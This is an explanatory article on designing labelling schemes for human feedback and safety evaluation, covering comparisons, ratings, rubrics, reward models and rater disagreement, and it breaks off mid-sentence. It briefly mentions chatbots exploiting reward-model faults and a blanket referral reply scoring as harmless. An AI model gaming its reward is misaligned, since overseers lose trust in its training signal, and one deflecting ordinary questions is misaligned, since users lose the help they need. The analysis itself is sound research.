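# Designing labelling schemes for human feedback and safety evaluation data

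## What a labelling scheme is and where the labels are used

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. They read a chatbot's replies and record which of two is better, whether one is harmful, or how good it is on a scale. The companies use these judgements to train the next version of the chatbot and to test it. Each recorded judgement is a label, and a person who makes labels is a rater. A labelling scheme is the set of choices that turns judgements into data: what the raters look at, what question they answer, which answers they may give, what instructions they follow, who they are, how many of them judge each item, and how their answers are combined into one value.

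Teams often make these choices without noticing them. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They concluded that many of the decisions go undocumented because teams take them as defaults. They propose treating labelling as measurement in the social scientist's sense. Researchers explicitly define a concept, develop an instrument to capture it (here, the labelling scheme), apply the instrument to particular cases, and check the resulting measurements.

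### The parts of a scheme

In an invented example, a developer wants labels for two chatbot responses to a user who takes a prescribed sleeping tablet and asks whether two glasses of wine are safe this evening. Response A reads: "No. Alcohol and sleeping tablets both sedate you, and together they can leave you dangerously drowsy. Skip the wine on any night you take the tablet." Response B reads: "I can't advise on medicines. Please ask your pharmacist."

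The item is the thing that gets the label. Here it could be the user's question, one response, or the pair. For an AI agent that acts on a computer, it could be the record of everything the agent did. The choice of item affects what can be counted later. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotyping. Her team switched from labelling single sentences to labelling longer stretches of dialogue, expecting raters to agree more. As a result, a remark that a lawyer repeated three times counted only once, although repetition is part of what sways a listener.

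The construct is the property that the label should measure, and its name alone is not enough to define it. "Harmful" might mean that a user who follows the response could come to harm, in which case response B is clearly harmless. It might also cover a response that fails to warn the user, so that she goes ahead and pours the wine, in which case B looks worse than A.

The question puts the construct into words for the rater. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts an instruction to evaluate whether an output is offensive with the question "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" A rater can answer no to one and yes to the other without contradiction, and Coyne ties such wordings to the different roles raters may play. The response format determines whether the rater answers with yes or no, a rating, a comparison, a choice from a set of options, or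 free text. A format is a forced choice if the rater must pick exactly one option, with no tie and no "can't tell".

Instructions settle points that the question leaves open, such as whether a polite referral to a pharmacist counts as helpful. Longer instructions settle more of these points but are harder for raters to absorb.

A labelling scheme also specifies who the raters are and how their answers are combined. Raters may be medical experts, trained staff or crowdworkers hired through an online platform, and each item may go to one rater or several. When several raters label an item, a combining rule turns their answers into what the dataset stores. If three out of five raters prefer A, majority rule stores "A", while a rule that keeps the share stores 0.6. Some of the researchers interviewed believed that their items were truly ambiguous but still had to produce a gold label, the single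 label that counts as correct, because the next stage of the project required one.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) is a useful model of a labelling scheme with most of its parts written down. Each item pairs an original text with an altered version, and raters choose which one a well-calibrated reader should prefer. Three raters with competence in the text's field label every pair without seeing one another's answers. They first label a shared batch of practice items, discuss them, and discard those labels. The scheme also records which text appeared first on the screen, so that a habit of choosing the first one would show up in the data. A rater who objects that a text claims more than its evidence supports must quote the offending words, so that later readers can inspect disagreements rather than only count them.

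### One pair, four records

Suppose five raters label the wine responses in four different formats. For the last format they use a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a rater judges one at a time:

1. The response warns against combining the tablet with alcohol.
2. It answers the question that the user asked.
3. It refers the user to a pharmacist or doctor.
4. A lay reader can understand it.

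The answers below are invented, and appear in the same order of raters throughout.

| Format | Question | Raters' answers | What the dataset stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which response is better? | A, A, A, B, B | A |
| Yes-or-no harm label | Is this response harmful? | A: no, no, no, yes, no. B: no from all five | A: no. B: no |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | How helpful is this response? | A: 5, 4, 4, 2, 3. B: 2, 3, 2, 4, 4 | A: 3.6. B: 3.0 |
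| Rubric | Does the response meet each criterion? | All five agree: A meets 1, 2 and 4; B meets 3 and 4 | A: 0.75. B: 0.50 |

The comparison doesn't record why the labeller chose one response, how much better they thought it was, or whether either response was good. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) stresses that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

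The harm label does not distinguish the two responses. The fourth rater's worry about A was outvoted four to one, so it is lost, and the record does not show that B withheld a warning. A chatbot that referred every medical question to a pharmacist could score very well on this label.

Ratings record how good the raters thought each response was, so a reader can tell a good pair from a bad one. But they still don't include the raters' reasons, and the average hides how the ratings were spread. Only one of the five raters gave B a middling score, although its average is 3.0. The data also don't show whether one rater's 4 means the same as another's.

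The rubric records some of the reasons, but it omits anything nobody thought to write down, such as B's curt tone. Its total also depends on weights that the raters didn't choose. With equal weights, A wins by 0.75 to 0.50. If the developer gives the referral to a pharmacist three times the weight of each other criterion, B wins with 4 points out of 6 to A's 3, even though no rater has changed an answer.

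### Where the labels go

Developers mostly use comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how well raters would like the response. Lambert explains that developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and adding a small layer that outputs a score. In training, the reward model scores both responses of a pair, and the procedure adjusts it until the chosen response tends to score higher. The Bradley-Terry formula links the gap in scores to the probability of the choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, explains that adding the same amount to every score would leave the fit unchanged, because only the gap matters. A response's score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other response's score.

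The developer then trains the chatbot against the reward model by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A rater's choice between two replies about wine can therefore affect replies to questions that no rater ever read. Liu and colleagues explain that developers use comparisons for a practical reason, which is that people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. They also warn that a chatbot in training can learn to exploit faults in the reward model without getting any better. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

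Much of the raters' disagreement is lost before this process begins. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), reward models learn to predict the majority label, and developers filter out or give less weight to items on which raters split. The three-to-two vote on the wine responses would become a plain "A", or the item might be filtered out.

Some methods don't use a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, the best known, trains the chatbot directly on labelled pairs, making the chosen response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can train the chatbot on single responses marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which users provide during ordinary use.

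The yes-or-no harm label suits a safety classifier, a model that sorts content into safe and unsafe so that a developer can block the unsafe content. Meta's Llama Guard is one example. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on testing chatbots for mental health, warns that such a classifier learns contested judgements as if they were settled fact. In the wine example, if the fourth rater had been the only one, the classifier would have been trained to treat plain advice about a medicine as unsafe.

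Developers also use labels to score evaluations. They run a chatbot on a fixed set of prompts and report a result such as the share of responses that raters call harmful, or the average rubric score. A wrong label in the training data makes the chatbot slightly worse, while one in a test skews the developer's assessment of it. If experts cannot agree on what a good response is, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* points out, the score measures agreement with only some of them.

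### Model judges, and why people still label

A model judge is a language model that labels outputs in place of human raters. The developer gives it the user's question, one or more responses, and directions for judging, and it returns a verdict. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test for chatbots. Under this prompt, the judge chooses between two assistants or declares a tie. It is told to weigh qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, and not to favour a response for its length or position. A model judge therefore works from a labelling scheme, as a human rater does, with a question, a response format and instructions.

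A developer who relies on a model judge needs some human labels to check it against. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots react when users disagree with them, had a judge label every response and an expert label a sample of 320, using the same written definitions that the judge had in its prompt. A second expert then labelled 100 of the 320 without seeing either earlier set of labels. Comparing the two experts' labels helps show whether mismatches between the judge and the first expert arise because the judge is poor or because the categories are so fine that experts also disagree about them.

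Checks of this kind can be small. Labelling by hand throughout a reinforcement learning run is infeasible, so for *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) two authors scored the responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, using the same rubrics as the judge.

Checking judges is only one reason developers still pay for human labels in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists data generated by other models among the training material, but also mentions paid workers who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Lambert holds that people remain essential for establishing the correct answers in benchmarks and for work at the limit of what models can do, though he concedes that the balance between human and model labels in the latest systems is unknown. His rule of thumb is that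 human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and model-made data "low-noise and high-bias". This matters because collecting more labels reduces random noise but not bias. *The RAT* (2026), on the evaluation of systems that retrieve documents before answering, similarly argues that when a judge often passes bad answers, each of its labels carries so little information that even a great many cannot replace a modest number of human ones. Human labels are also needed when the aim is to find out what people prefer, however consistent a model's answers are.

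### Reliability and validity

Calling human raters "low-bias" is somewhat generous, because they share biases too. Lambert himself lists verbosity among the biases to watch for in preference data. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of responses for accuracy, and both unintentionally pick the longer response every time. They agree on all 100 pairs and would give the same answers a month later. But if the longer response is more accurate in only 55 of the pairs, 45 of each rater's labels are wrong.

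Reliability is how consistently repeated labelling of the same item gives the same result, and these labels are perfectly reliable. Validity is how well a label measures the construct it is meant to measure. Here the construct was accuracy, but the raters measured length. Agreement statistics would not have revealed the problem, because they compare raters only with one another. Teams still rely on them because agreement is easy to calculate and requires no correct answer for comparison. Several researchers who spoke to Harvey and colleagues knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but pursued it anyway because outsiders would expect to see it.

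Adding raters does not correct a shared preference for longer responses. Five raters with that preference will unanimously choose the longer response, and a reward model trained on their labels will score long answers highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* concludes more generally that the question of whether labels measure what they should logically comes before the question of how to combine them. The developer has to fix the length problem in another part of the scheme, for example by showing raters pairs of roughly equal length or having them check one factual claim at a time.

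## Binary labels, ratings and comparisons

To answer yes or no to "Is this response harmful?", a rater needs a threshold between harmless and harmful, and labels from several raters mean the same thing only if they all set that threshold in roughly the same place. Rating a response from 1 to 5 requires four thresholds, one between each rating and the next.

In a comparison, the rater picks the better of two responses to a prompt, so she doesn't have to decide what counts as good in general. She still has to weigh qualities against each other, because one response may be more accurate and the other easier to follow. In a forced choice, she must also pick a winner when she sees no difference.

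Developers can extend the plain comparison with a tie option, a strength question or a ranking. A tie option lets the rater answer that neither response is better, so she has to decide how small a difference to ignore. A strength question asks whether the preferred response is a little better or much better. Raters then need a shared idea of "much", which brings back some of the problems with rating scales. In a ranking, the rater puts several responses in order from best to worst. A ranking of k responses contains k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so ranking four responses supplies six. Comparisons taken from one ranking are always consistent with each other. A rater who judged the pairs one at a time might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but a developer who collected only rankings would not see this inconsistency.

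Real projects mix these formats. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) describes how OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for training chatbots on human feedback. Raters gave their preferences among several responses to each prompt, and OpenAI extracted every pairwise comparison from those preferences. Raters also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and gave binary labels for other properties, such as toxicity.

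### What a comparison tells a reward model

Written out, the Bradley-Terry formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. If response A in the wine example scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, then r_B − r_A is −0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 1/1.45, or about 0.69. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The formula can also be used to estimate the score gap from votes. If three raters out of five chose A, the value of r_A − r_B that best fits their votes is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.41.

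In training, the penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 0.8, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if she chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. If every rater chooses A, the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap widens, and only contrary choices, on this pair or on similar ones, limit the gap. The model therefore estimates the size of a gap from how often raters disagree. Five raters who all find A slightly better produce the same data as five who find it far better.

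Because only the gap between scores matters, one of two dangerous responses can still win a comparison. Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, and both responses comply, one with a workable method and the other with a garbled one. A rater told to pick the less harmful response picks the garbled one. If the reward model gives that response −8 and the other −9, the predicted probability is 0.73, the same as for two excellent responses with scores of 3 and 2. The reward model can learn that the chatbot should give neither answer if the dataset also contains comparisons in which a refusal beats responses like these. Otherwise the developer needs to ask raters about each response on its own, for example whether it is acceptable.

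### What a rating tells a developer

The usual way to model ratings is to suppose that the rater perceives a hidden score and reports which band of the scale it falls in. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, set out a general version for safety ratings. Each item has a severity that nobody can observe directly, each rater perceives that severity in her own way, and her chance of giving a rating of k or higher never falls as the severity she perceives rises. A common specific version, the threshold model, uses the same curve as Bradley-Terry:

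P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(t_k − s))

Here s is the severity the rater perceives, and t_k is her threshold for rating k, the severity at which she has a 50% chance of giving a rating of k or higher. The chance of a rating of exactly 2 is the chance of 2 or higher minus the chance of 3 or higher.

Two hypothetical raters score a response on a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Both perceive its severity as 1, but one rater's thresholds are all one unit higher than the other's, so she is less likely to give high ratings.

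| Thresholds for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Chance of 0 | Of 1 | Of 2 | Of 3 | Of 4 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1, 2 | 12% | 15% | 23% | 23% | 27% | 2.4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 27% | 23% | 23% | 15% | 12% | 1.6 |

The raters see the same harm, yet their average ratings differ by 0.8. If the developer splits the responses between them, part of the difference in ratings between responses will come from the raters. Yes-or-no labels have the same problem, because a yes-or-no question is a scale with a single threshold. If each rater's threshold for calling a response harmful is the point where she would have rated it 3, one says yes half the time and the other 27% of the time.

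Comparisons remove only the disagreements that come from raters using a scale differently. A rater who is severe about everything is severe about both responses in a pair, so her severity doesn't change which one she judges worse. The same is true if she uses a wider or narrower range of the scale than other raters. But if one rater thinks a blunt refusal does more harm than a risky answer, and another thinks the reverse, they will disagree in a comparison just as they would in a rating.

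A developer with many ratings from each rater can try to correct for differences in how raters use the scale, for example by subtracting each rater's average from their ratings. Mishra and colleagues warn that such simple corrections often fail, because these differences are more complicated than a constant shift or stretch. They therefore looked for a method that doesn't place all raters on one common scale.

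### How groups of raters respond to severity

Mishra and colleagues applied their method to two public datasets. The first contains AI-generated images paired with their prompts. Crowd raters scored each pair from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and trained raters who followed written guidelines labelled the same pairs safe or unsafe. The second contains 107,620 comments with toxicity scores from 0 to 4. The team grouped the image raters by ethnicity, age and gender, and the comment raters by religion, sexuality and age.

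Two measures describe each group's scores. The first is whether each step up the scale goes with a higher chance that the item is unsafe according to some reference, such as the trained raters' labels. The second is how well the scores separate unsafe items from safe ones. A group can do well on the second measure and badly on the first. If it gives most safe items a 0 and spreads the unsafe ones haphazardly over 1 to 4, its scores above 0 are a good warning of harm, but a 4 from that group indicates no more danger than a 1.

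The image data showed a similar pattern. Judged against the trained raters, the Latinx and East Asian groups ranked lowest on the step-by-step measure, although they separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups did. As the East Asian group's most common score rose from 1 to 3, the share of images that the trained raters had labelled unsafe did not consistently rise.

The groups ranked differently when the team used the rest of the crowd as the reference. Groups of Black raters then came lowest on both measures, which they had not done against the trained raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the written guidelines may have covered harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd as a whole judged differently. In the toxicity data, again with the crowd as the reference, LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important did worse on the step-by-step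 measure. Groups aged 18 to 24 had the best results on the two measures together.

A low figure here means that a group's scores differ from the chosen reference, but the group may well be right. The paper asks developers not to use the measures to exclude anyone. A 2 from one group doesn't reliably mean the same degree of harm as a 2 from another, so an image's mean rating depends partly on who rated it. Asking raters to compare images would remove whatever part of this effect comes from groups using the scale differently, but these data don't show how large that part is. If a group orders the images differently from the trained raters, that disagreement would remain.

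### Ties and strength of preference

Developers have often collected ratings of preference strength without using them. For the helpful-and-harmless data that Anthropic released in 2022, raters indicated how strongly they preferred the response they chose. Anthropic then trained its reward models only on which response won, giving every comparison equal weight. The public files contain only a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt, so later users can't recover how strong the preferences were.

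Meta used the strength of raters' preferences to train Llama 2 in 2023. Raters chose among four degrees, from significantly better to negligibly better, and the training procedure required the winner's score to lead by a larger margin when the preference was stronger. If the scores differ by 0.8, the penalty is 0.37 with no required margin and 0.80 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, reporting that it helped less as the data grew. Dsouza and Kovatchev observe that most recent work trains reward models only on which response won.

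They also had raters relabel 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data, with a tie option and two levels of preference strength. Raters found one response much better in 36% of the judgements, a little better in 44%, and no different in 20%. Under a forced choice, they would have had to pick a winner in that last 20%, and a standard reward model would have given those picks the same weight as the clear preferences.

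A tie option alone doesn't solve this, because the usual training procedure throws ties away. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses them to train a reward model for AI-generated video. Raters mark each video separately as pass or fail on a single property, such as whether a body is deformed, and the team builds pairs from these marks. A pass beats a fail, even if the two videos come from different prompts, and two passes count as a tie. For a tied pair, the training penalty is the average of the penalties for a win for each video. It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 apart, so training draws the scores of passing videos together.

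Lian and colleagues want this because a reward model without such a restraint can give some passing videos very high scores for a superficial feature, which a video generator in training would then learn to produce. They don't treat two failed videos as tied, since one may be far worse than the other, and the same is true of two harmful chatbot responses. Their pass marks also provide a judgement of each item by itself that holds across prompts, which was missing in the case of the poisoned dog.

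### Whether raters agree more when they compare

Developers often prefer comparisons to ratings because they expect raters to answer them more consistently. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested that belief with the 720 items, half from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and half from the harmlessness part. Their raters were 33 computer science graduate students with an hour of training. Each student rated responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, compared the same responses in pairs. Two students labelled each item.

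Neither the ratings nor the comparisons were clearly more reliable. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons with strength. These figures are not quite comparable, because one concerns the score of a single response and the other the difference between two. A fairer test is to derive a preference from the ratings by checking which response scored higher. Two students gave the same verdict on 54% of items when preferences were derived this way and on 59% when they compared responses directly, with kappas of 0.38 and 0.40. One student favoured A and the other B slightly less often in the ratings, on 14% of items against 19%.

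The preference implied by a student's ratings also matched her own direct comparison only 60% of the time. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency, which only repeating the same task would reveal. But the items that provoked strong disagreement in one format were mostly different from those that did in the other, and Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things. They deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations, so a tighter definition might narrow the difference.

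In the video study, Lian and colleagues had five raters label a subset of videos using both pass-or-fail labels and comparisons. Raw agreement was 77% for pass or fail and 55% for comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that allows for chance, was 0.49 for pass or fail and 0.35 for comparisons. The researchers attribute the lower agreement on comparisons to pairs of similar quality, where raters have to break a tie subjectively.

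That explanation is plausible, and it limits how far the result generalizes. Agreement on comparisons depends heavily on which pairs the raters see, and pairs with an obvious winner would have produced much higher agreement. The pass-or-fail question also concerned definite faults. Raters can check whether a hand has six fingers more easily than whether a chatbot was condescending. Neither study supports treating comparisons as the more reliable format by default, and a developer would learn more by having a few raters label the same hundred items in both formats.

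### Whether a finer scale trains a less toxic model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on finer and coarser versions of the same ratings to test how the label format affects the trained model. Agreement between raters doesn't show this effect.

The researchers recruited people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They removed about a quarter of the recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving the same answer throughout, which left 1,095. Each person rated five responses on five properties: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. For each property, the rater chose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 distinct pairs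 of prompt and response, with about three raters per pair. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering so that raters would see bad ones.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In separate experiments they varied whose ratings they used, how fine the scale was, the training method, and how they combined several raters' answers (keeping every rating beat taking a majority vote). For the experiment on scales, they made three versions of the toxicity ratings. One kept all five points, one merged the two kinds of agreement and the two kinds of disagreement to leave three points, and the binary version also dropped the neutral answers. They trained each model on each version with Direct Preference Optimization.

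Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to score the trained models' outputs for toxicity from 0 to 1. Two human experts checked 50 outputs, and their agreement with the automatic scores averaged 85% across toxicity and emotional awareness. In the pooled results for all seven models, training on the 5-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for the 3-point version and 0.198 for the binary version. The 5-point reduction is about 22% larger than the binary one. Ali and colleagues infer that reducing feedback to binary choices wastes information about what people prefer.

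The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because no rater answered a yes-or-no question. The team produced the coarser labels by merging answers from the 5-point scale. Someone who ticks "agree" beside a mildly rude response might well answer no to "Is this toxic?", and someone who ticks "neutral" would have to choose yes or no. The team acknowledges that merging may not preserve what raters meant and recommends collecting each format directly.

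Leaving out the neutral answers reduces the amount of data as well as making the scale coarser. The step from five points to three, which merges "agree" with "strongly agree", accounts for 0.017 of the total gap of 0.044. The step from three points to two, which removes the neutral answers, accounts for 0.027, more than half of the gap. A good part of the apparent advantage of a finer scale may therefore come from keeping the neutral answers.

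The team trained the models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs, so it had to turn the ratings into preferred and rejected responses. Suppose one response got "agree" for toxicity and another got "strongly agree". The 5-point version can rank them, but they tie in both coarser versions. Standard DPO ignores how far apart two ratings were. Finer labels might therefore have helped by supplying more pairs, or different ones, without teaching the models anything about degrees of toxicity. The paper only briefly describes how the team built its pairs, so this explanation remains open.

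The p-values that Ali and colleagues report are also odd. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the scales really performed alike, and theirs are 0.0141 for the 5-point scale against the binary one and 0.0140 for the 5-point scale against the 3-point one. They call the advantage over the 3-point scale marginal, although the two p-values are almost identical. The 5-point scale's lead over the binary scale (0.044) is also more than twice its lead over the 3-point scale (0.017), so the p-values can match only if the binary result was much noisier than the 3-point one. The order of the three scales is believable, but the exact sizes of the differences are less reliable. The experiment also doesn't show whether ratings are better than comparisons, because the team collected no direct comparisons.

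In some tasks raters barely use the middle of a rating scale. Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, wanted to train a model to ask good questions about research papers. They began by rating such questions from 1 to 5 for effort, use of evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through the labelling, over 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5, so merging the scale into two values would have lost very little information. In the final study they labelled each quality as present or absent.

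Peer-review questions are very different from toxic replies, and the raters in this pilot were the paper's own authors, who may have had firmer ideas of what they were looking for than a crowd would. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, who rated overall quality without a definition, spread their answers fairly evenly over the same five points. How much a 5-point scale adds seems to depend on the construct and the raters. A developer can check this early, as Sharma and colleagues did, by counting how often raters choose the middle of the scale.

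## Splitting one judgement into several labels

A finer scale gives a more exact answer to the same question. A developer can also ask several questions about the same item and record each answer separately. This helps most when a single label would have to combine conflicting qualities, such as when a response is both accurate and dangerous.

| Kind of label | What the rater records |
|---|---|
| Separate attributes | An answer for each of a few broad qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness |
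| Harm categories | Which kinds of harm are involved, from a fixed list |
| Severity level | How bad the harm would be |
| Single-rule label | Whether the response breaks one written rule |
| Rubric | Whether the response meets each of several criteria, which a formula turns into a score |
| Marks on the text | Which words are at fault |
| Written reason | Why the rater answered as she did, in her own words |

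Every response is helpful to some degree, but most belong to no harm category. A rule and a rubric criterion can have the same wording, but a rule applies to every item and its label is not combined with others. A rubric's criteria may apply to only one prompt, and they are all combined into one score. Raters can add marks or a written reason to any of the other labels.

### Three of these labels on the wine responses

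In the earlier example, a user asked whether she could drink two glasses of wine after taking a sleeping tablet. Response A told her not to, response B referred her to a pharmacist, and raters preferred A by three votes to two. Suppose the same five raters answer more specific questions. Their answers are again invented and listed in the same order.

| Kind of label | Question | Raters' answers |
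|---|---|---|
| Separate attributes | Which response is more helpful? | A, A, A, B, B |
| | Which response is less risky? | A, A, B, B, B |
| Single-rule label | Does the response warn about a dangerous combination of drugs? | A: yes from all five. B: no from all five |
| Marks on the text | Which words could lead to harm? | A: the fourth rater marks "on any night you take the tablet". B: no marks |

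The answers to the two attribute questions explain most of the split vote. Four raters each favoured one response on both attributes. The third rater found A more helpful but B less risky. Her overall vote for A, which decided the result, means that she put helpfulness first.

All five raters called B harmless and overlooked its missing warning. The single-rule label records the omission, but only because somebody had thought in advance to write a rule about warnings.

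The mark shows why the fourth rater called A harmful. She thinks the user might skip the tablet on evenings when she would rather drink. A developer can fix that by changing a few words. But raters can't mark the fault in B, because it is something the response leaves out.

### Asking about helpfulness and harm separately

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses an example to explain why a single preference can be hard to give. A user asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and points out the legal risks, and another gives a full, well-organised answer. The full answer does more of what the user asked, but the refusal is safer. Two raters could agree on both points and still prefer different responses because they disagree about which quality matters more.

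In the *Safe RLHF* project, raters first checked each prompt and response together against 14 categories of harm, and labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For comparison, the team also collected single overall preferences for the responses from its first round of training.

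Raters agreed with one another on 69.00% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of the safety judgements, but on only 61.65% of the overall preferences. When the researchers inspected a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate helpfulness and safety labels, but fewer than 80% of the overall preferences.

These results fit the explanation that raters weigh the two qualities differently, but they come from a single comparison, and Dai and colleagues don't report how many items it covered or how uncertain the percentages are. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a related dataset from the same university, also used separate rankings. Its raters agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, about the level that Dai and colleagues found with one overall question. This shows that separate questions don't guarantee high agreement,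 but not that splitting failed, because the two projects differed in other ways.

The *BeaverTails* raters agreed much more often about whether a response was safe or unsafe, on 81.68% of labels. That question may be easier. Raters can easily see that two sets of instructions for making a drug are both unsafe and still struggle to decide which is worse.

Raters also need help keeping the questions separate. In early discussions with the labelling team, Dai and colleagues found that raters might have trouble understanding qualities that researchers had artificially separated. They wrote two guides, one on the harm categories and one on the difference between the rankings. They also tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers. A less carefully chosen group might confuse the two qualities.

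A rater's impression from one question can carry over to the next, which psychologists call the halo effect. A rater who has just called a response dangerous may mark it down for clarity as well. Both projects linked the answers by design, because raters could see the safety labels from the first stage while they ranked. *BeaverTails* also required every safe response to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness. This requirement keeps the labels consistent, but a wrong safety label produces wrong rankings unless a rater notices and flags it. A developer who wants independent answers can give each question to different raters, or ask the questions on different days.

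### What clinicians' preferences leave out

Separate questions would add little if raters' overall preferences already reflected their views on each quality. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferred, Not Safer*. More than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries compared answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and recorded 26,804 preferences. They also scored answers on several criteria, using a scale of −2 (dangerous or seriously misleading), −1 (notable problems), 0 (mixed), +1 (good with minor problems) and +2 (strong).

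For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could set a clinician's preference beside her own scores for the same two answers.

| Criterion | Preferred answer scored lower | Preferred answer scored no higher | Preferred answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 58.5% |

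In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer scored no higher on any available criterion. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety.

That reading is too strong, because "no higher" includes pairs in which both answers were equally safe. If two answers about hay fever both score +2 for harmlessness, the clinician has to choose on other grounds. Of the 46.0% for harmlessness, only 4.0 points are cases in which she preferred the answer she considered less safe. The other 42.0 points are ties, and the paper doesn't report how many involved two good answers. Where the harmlessness scores differed, she preferred the safer answer 93% of the time (54.0 out of 58.0), and the equivalent figure for accuracy is 97%.

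The halo effect may have raised even these percentages, because the same clinician gave both the preference and the scores. Someone who likes an answer may score it generously on everything.

The ties are the better argument for separate labels. A preference between two equally safe answers looks the same in the data as a preference between two equally dangerous ones, as happened with the poisoned dog. In the study's questions about electrocardiograms, 89.9% of responses failed on accuracy or harmlessness, meaning they scored −1 or −2. A clinician comparing two misread electrocardiograms still picks one as better, and that preference doesn't show that both are wrong. Separate scores do, and they also show how the responses failed, with 86.9% failing on accuracy and only 24.4% on harmlessness.

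Elhassan and colleagues also tried to find out what drives preferences. They predicted each choice from the differences between the two answers, first in accuracy and harmlessness, and then in length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features. The pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model no better than guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness and 0.588 for the surface features. Whether an answer refused or referred the user elsewhere explained almost nothing.

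The difference between 0.551 and 0.588 is small, and the two groups of features overlap heavily, since all the features together reached only 0.731, far below the sum of the separate figures. Treating completeness as a surface feature is also questionable in medicine, because an answer that omits a warning is both less complete and less safe. The analysis does show that clinicians respond to more than safety, as one would expect when they are asked which answer is better.

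Rankings of whole models are harder to interpret, because different models answered different questions. GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians preferred most, received a failing harmlessness score in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up. Across the 12 models listed, preference and harmlessness failures were almost uncorrelated (about −0.06). One of the paper's charts gives −0.61, which doesn't match the listed figures.

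### Combining the separate labels

A developer who collects separate labels must still combine them to train one chatbot or publish one ranking. Elhassan and colleagues built a safety-adjusted ranking by reversing some of the clinicians' preferences. If a clinician preferred A but gave B a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy, they counted her vote as one for B. Under this rule, the difference between a +1 and a +2 on either criterion outweighs everything else she considered. A developer may have good reasons to rank models this way, but the rule replaces the clinician's view of the trade-off with the researchers' view.

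In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues combined the labels during training. They trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and a "cost model" on the harmlessness comparisons together with the safe-or-unsafe labels. For each labelled response, the cost model's training includes the penalty

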